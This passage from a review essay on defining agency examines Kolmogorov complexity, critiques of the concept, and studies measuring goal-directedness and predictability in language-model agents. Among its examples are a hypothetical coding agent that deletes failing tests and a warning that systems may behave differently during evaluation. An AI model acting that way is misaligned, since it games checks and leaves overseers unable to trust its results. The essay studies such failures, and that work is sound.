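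### Complexity can only be bounded from above

A further difficulty for definitions based on Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose that one could. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. If this second program were at most a million bits long, the string's complexity would also be at most a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the program were longer, replacing one million with a large enough number would lead to the same contradiction.

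An observer who runs all programs in parallel, and records the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x and stopped, will eventually reach K(x). But the observer generally can't tell when the recorded length is K(x), because some shorter programs are still running and might yet print x.

This affects the two families of definitions differently. Under the first, an observer could show that a system fails the requirement by finding a short program for its record, but could not generally certify that it passes. Under the second, an observer can write down a goal description to prove that it takes at most 158 bits, but proving that no device description is shorter is much harder.

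The problem is worse for measures that subtract one complexity from another. Suppose compression software reduces a signal to 1,000 bits without a regulator and 400 bits with one, so Ruffini's gap appears to be 600 bits. If the unregulated signal came from a pseudorandom generator, its true complexity might be only 200 bits, which would make the gap −200 if the 400-bit figure is correct. If the 1,000-bit figure is correct but the regulated signal's true complexity is 50 bits, the gap is 950. Upper limits on both complexities therefore don't even determine whether the regulator simplified the signal. The telos margin has the same problem.

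### What can still be tested

These results don't prevent anyone from judging a particular system. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but a programmer who reads a thermostat's one-line rule can easily prove that it turns the heater on below 20 °C.

Limiting the time and the situations also helps. Suppose a deterministic system always acts within a fixed time and receives one of ten possible observations at each step. There are only 100,000 possible sequences of observations over five steps, so a computer can check them all. Over 20 steps there are 100 billion billion, too many to check in practice, but the question is still decidable.

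A time limit makes complexity computable for the same reason. The observer can run every program shorter than the record, stop each one after a fixed number of steps, and keep the shortest that prints the record. Running them all is far too slow for long records, so researchers use smaller sets of programs. Orseau and colleagues, for example, could calculate the probability of an agent in their grid world because their devices responded to only 24 situations.

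Statistical tests can handle systems that are too large to check completely. Suppose testers disturb a system in 300 randomly chosen ways and it reaches the same target every time. If it failed after 1% or more of such disturbances, this result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. The test gives good evidence about typical disturbances of the kind the testers sampled, but much weaker evidence about rare ones. A system that behaved differently on one day of the year would pass if the testers never varied the date.

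### Doubts about the concept

Some critics think agency is the wrong thing to look for. In biology, some researchers argue that all organisms have agency, including those without a nervous system. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reply in *Biological agency* (2025) that this perspective is theoretically unsound and that no evidence suggests it could advance experimental research. They argue that feedback mechanisms evolved through natural selection explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used for human behaviour. According to the article, applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

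"Biological agency" criticises proponents of biological agency for claiming that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence, but objects that the paper's target is too broad.

This criticism barely affects definitions that don't treat agency as an alternative to mechanisms. Feedback fully explains how a thermostat works, but the thermostat's goal is still a convenient way to predict the room's temperature. Bourrat and Barron (2026) make a similar case for biology in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, arguing that explanations based on goals can be shorter and require less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, although they risk leaving things out.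 DiFrisco and Gawne's challenge still applies to anyone who wants to use the concept of agency for more than this.

Timaite and Castelle raise a different objection, from sociology and anthropology, in *Agents without Agency* (2025). They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another when they hold someone accountable, rather than a property of an individual system. The attribution can vary with the observer and the social or legal setting. For example, if a self-driving car has an accident with a person at the wheel, it may be unclear whether that person or the company that designed the car is answerable.

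Timaite and Castelle examined six influential definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six included some control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. The roboticist Tim Smithers defined autonomy as self-steering that an observer cannot predict, but still treated it as a property of the individual. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because this can shift the blame for failures onto the products.

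Timaite and Castelle's account is useful for deciding who should answer for what a system does, but less useful for predicting what the system will do. A torpedo will follow a ship whether or not anyone holds the torpedo accountable. Under their account, a new law could also turn a system into an agent without changing anything it does. MEG scores measure how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour. Timaite and Castelle regard talk of "increasing" agency as nonsensical, but a critic can refuse to call this quantity agency without denying that it varies.

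Agency may not be a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects real divisions in the world and not just human interests. Gold is a standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons. Agency may be more like "weed", a useful word whose application depends on what the gardener wants. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that facts about personal identity consist in other, more basic facts. If the same is true of agency, calling something an agent is a convenient summary of how it remembers, plans and responds to changes, and the summary may mislead when people apply it to unfamiliar systems.

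People who treat agency as a natural kind may also assume that all agents are imperfect versions of one ideal, usually a system that maximises a single utility function. A common argument for this ideal is that anyone with circular preferences can lose money by paying for a series of trades that ends where it began. But this argument doesn't show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Someone may have no preference between living in Rome and Oslo without regarding them as exactly equal. They can avoid such losses by exchanging their present home only for one they clearly prefer.

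A defender can reply that useful scientific categories often have blurred edges, as biological species do. Evolution also gives a reason to expect memory, feedback and planning to occur together in animals that move around and look for food. Machines often have some of these traits without the others. Rule 110 can carry out any computation but has no goal, while a thermostat corrects its errors without planning. An observer who sees one sign of agency therefore has more reason to expect the others in an animal than in a machine.

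## What do the definitions say about language models and the agents built on them?

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, and an ordinary program uses those probabilities to pick one. Whether the output is incompressible depends on how the program picks, which an engineer can change without changing the model.

### Half a bit per token

Suppose a model is repairing a faulty program and the entropy of its next token averages half a bit. Most tokens are nearly certain, but sometimes several are about equally likely, such as two names for the same variable. If a physical source of randomness determines each choice, a reply of 10,000 tokens contains about 5,000 bits that cannot be compressed further, even by somebody who has the model and the prompt. A reply twice as long contains about twice as many, so the model meets the linear-growth condition.

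Now suppose the program draws its tokens using a pseudorandom generator with a 64-bit seed. No reader could tell the difference, but however long the reply is, it contains at most 64 bits of information beyond the model, the prompt and the sampling program. If the program always takes the most probable token (deterministic decoding), the reply contains no additional information. The same limits apply to an agent that searches the web or runs code, as long as the observer also has the results.

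The repaired program may work equally well in all three cases, because nothing depends on the variable's name. Where random choices do affect the result, they can cause mistakes, so extra randomness may make a system's behaviour more complex and its work worse. Whether a system meets the incompressibility requirement therefore depends on a setting that has little to do with goals. The Turing completeness requirement has a similar defect, because meeting it depends mostly on the memory attached to the model.

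### Compression as a measure of ability

*Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) uses compression to measure how able a system is, not whether it is an agent. Two people with the same model, tools and settings get the same output from the same seed. One can therefore send the other a text by trying seeds until one produces it, or something that serves equally well, and sending only that seed's number. If they agree to try 1,024 seeds, this takes 10 bits, plus 1 bit to signal that the search succeeded. If no seed works, the sender encodes the text token by token, which takes more bits the less probable the tokens are. The measure of ability is the average number of bits over a set of tasks, with fewer bits meaning a more able system.

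The measure also gives each component a value in bits. For example, naming a chess move by its first and last squares takes 12 bits, because there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations. If the system includes a program that lists the 30 or so legal moves, naming one takes only about 5 bits, so the program saves about 7. Qin and Zhang ran small experiments with reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, questions answered from retrieved documents, and stories that only had to keep their meaning. Added components shortened the code in all five. The measure can also distinguish between two systems that both fail nearly every time, which a success rate can't do.

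None of this shows whether a system is an agent, because the code describes a target that somebody else chose, such as a move from another player's game. A routine that reverses text, for example, saves many bits on reversed text but has no goal. *Agents and Devices* instead compares descriptions of the system's own behaviour.

### Finding the way through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in both a language model's behaviour and its internal states. They gave the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated 300 grids, ran the model ten times on each, and counted how many of its moves were optimal.

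On the smallest grids 97% of moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. The model made no mistakes on open floors, but only 67% of its moves in the mazes were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the task drives the behaviour, not incidental features of the grid. But the comparison is weak if the original grids had no preferred direction. A habit of heading right would then help as often on the original grids as on the reflected ones, so the averages would match even if the model had that habit.

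Mazes with keys give better evidence. In one version, the model had to collect a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it did so in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. This resembles the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because removing the door changes what collecting the key achieves, and the model's choices mostly responded to that change.

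Even without the door, three quarters of the model's few non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another version, the maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. An observer could describe this as a weak second goal or a habit, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

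The researchers recorded the model's internal states (the numbers its intermediate layers produced) just before it began to reason about a move. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to infer from those numbers what each square of the grid contained. The probe correctly identified roughly 70% of squares. It placed the goal and the model less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls.

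On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than to a missing goal. Some of this agreement is chance, because at least one of the four directions is optimal wherever a route exists. Even on an unrelated map, a quarter or more of the mistakes would be optimal. In the mazes, only 37% of the mistakes were optimal on the decoded map.

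The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one (87% versus 82.5%). This is a problem if the decoded map is supposed to show what the model believed. The researchers blame their method, which reduced a blurred map to one position for the goal and one for the model. Allowing several candidate positions reversed the result, but it also gave any move more chances to count as optimal.

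After the model had reasoned, the decoded map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Before reasoning, the second probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases. Guessing each move independently would succeed in 0.1% of cases, although a route that keeps going in one direction is easier to guess than this figure suggests.

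These results show that information about the goal was present, but they don't show that the model used it in the form the probes read. When the researchers altered the numbers in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, the model's moves stayed the same. Its choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the move. The study also doesn't show that the model compared possible routes internally, as Hubinger's definition of an optimiser requires.

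### Abilities that go unused

A system that fails because it has a poor map may still be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for this by measuring how fully a system uses the abilities it has. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R_c is the best average result that its abilities would allow. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers of 17 cm but builds towers of 16 cm, its score is one half. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1. Maximum entropy goal-directedness makes no such allowance for ability.

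Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025 on four tasks. In the first, the models had to find the two tallest blocks by measuring them. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, which the models could reduce by measuring repeatedly and averaging. In the second, they had to sort blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, they had to build those towers while the environment sometimes replaced their action with a random one or inserted a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth combined all three. To estimate R_c, they tested each ability separately and simulated how well a model with those abilities could do.

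No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they had to work out the arrangement first.

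The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead. The scores are also a poor guide to current systems, because the tested models are a year and a half old and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

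### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a system fails at the task it was given, it may be pursuing some other goal or no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell these apart by running a model on the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

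If an agent's code passes a software test in a fraction p of runs, then with the squared errors that Hägele and colleagues use for programming tasks, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is therefore p. The error is all bias on a test that the code never passes, and 90% variance on one that it passes nine times in ten. Bias alone is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because a model that lacks necessary knowledge will also fail every time.

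Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

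Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently over many steps. Hägele and colleagues describe language models, before reinforcement learning, as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers".

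Inconsistent errors count against describing a system as an optimiser because no goal predicts them. Suppose two programming agents each fail in 30 runs out of 100. One deletes the tests in every failed run, while the other goes wrong in a different way each time. An observer can explain the first agent's failures in one short sentence, by supposing that it wants to get rid of failing tests. The observer has to list 30 separate accidents to explain the second agent's failures, so attributing a goal to that agent saves fewer bits and gives worse predictions.

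The second agent's record is also more complex, so the incompressibility requirement would favour it. But the extra complexity, like the coin-flipping device's, does not steer anything. Unlike matching pennies, answering a chemistry question involves no opponent who could benefit from predicting the answers.

The split between bias and variance also depends on how the model's output is sampled. With a fixed prompt and deterministic decoding, every run is identical, so all error counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this on the exam questions by changing the worked examples in the prompt from run to run. The split also depends on what counts as the system. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Thirty-two copies that pool their answers are therefore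 more coherent than one, although an agent can't try 32 irreversible actions and average them.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with known right answers, where they think developers had trained the models towards the right objective. If the training objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate. The Hugging Face incident that Levine cites also doesn't look like scattered error, because it involved a shared goal.

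### What past behaviour leaves open

Even a perfectly consistent system may be hard to predict in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this for a case that favours the observer. In that case, the system predicts the effects of its actions perfectly in its familiar environment, it always takes the action with the best predicted outcome, and the observer knows how it scores outcomes.

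In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Forty percent of its past patients had good blood pressure. Among those patients, A cured everyone and B cured half. Among the other 60%, each treatment cured a third. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The data don't settle whether the system will choose A, though it seems obvious that it will.

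Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure was good, so the system could believe almost anything about them. The first 40% give A an advantage of 20 percentage points across all patients, and the rest could raise or lower that by up to 60 points. The system might therefore believe that A is 80 points better than B or 40 points worse, and both beliefs fit everything it has done so far.

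If 90% of past patients had had good blood pressure, with the same cure rates, A's advantage would have been 45 points. The remaining 10% could change this by at most 10 points, so an observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose B. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Watching a system in several environments narrows the range of its possible beliefs. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

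Uncertainty about the system's goal widens the limits that Bellot and colleagues calculate. Suppose the system values its own idea of health, which agrees with a real cure at least 90% of the time. The limits in the original example then become 82 points better and 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to a real cure, past behaviour sets no limit.

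The system in this example is unpredictable because the observer doesn't know what it believes. The cause isn't randomness or a long computation, since the system could be deterministic and fast. Knowing a system's goal is therefore enough to predict its behaviour only if the observer also knows its relevant beliefs. A safety tester who has watched an agent behave well in one setting has the same problem when a company deploys it in another.

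### What practitioners look for

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects the criteria and tests that researchers and companies apply to AI agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own processes and tool use. Neither definition mentions unpredictability or universal computation.

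The compendium itself grades systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency in memory, context and intent). Autonomy here means the ability to work without human intervention, a much plainer sense than in Azadi's theorems. One of the scales that Lassiter and Bent include runs from a user who operates the agent to a user who only observes it.

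Several of the tests penalise unpredictability. An agent scores well for consistency if repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. It scores well for predictability if its stated confidence matches its results, for example if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% confident. The coin-flipping device would score badly for consistency of steps.

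One of the consistency formulas needs correction. It divides the variance of an agent's outcomes by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so an agent that succeeds nine times in ten gets the same score as one that succeeds five times in ten. The accompanying instructions divide by 0.25, the largest possible variance, which gives the two agents different scores.

The first family's ideas appear only in a scale of goal complexity that Lassiter and Bent take from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Agents with the simplest goals respond in highly predictable ways, and agents become less predictable as their goals become more complex. The top level involves problems "beyond traditional complexity classifications", such as undecidable ones. On this scale, unpredictability is a by-product of complex goals, not a condition for being an agent. The undecidable problems are also ones the agent works on, not questions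 about its future.

The criterion closest to universality is generality, the range of tasks an agent can master. Its highest level covers every cognitive task people can do, but an agent that has mastered only one game still qualifies for the lowest level.

Legal researchers have proposed criteria that are also based on goals. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) score systems from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without a prompt), temporal commitment and coherence. They use the average score to sort systems into five levels, with closer human oversight at higher levels. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3, so they suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses. They haven't tested the method on real systems, and they warn that a system might behave differently during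 evaluation.

Chiappetta and Mahari's criteria also depend on design choices, but these choices affect how a system pursues goals. Limiting an agent's memory, for example, makes it less able to keep to a plan from one day to the next, while replacing a physical source of randomness with a seed does not.
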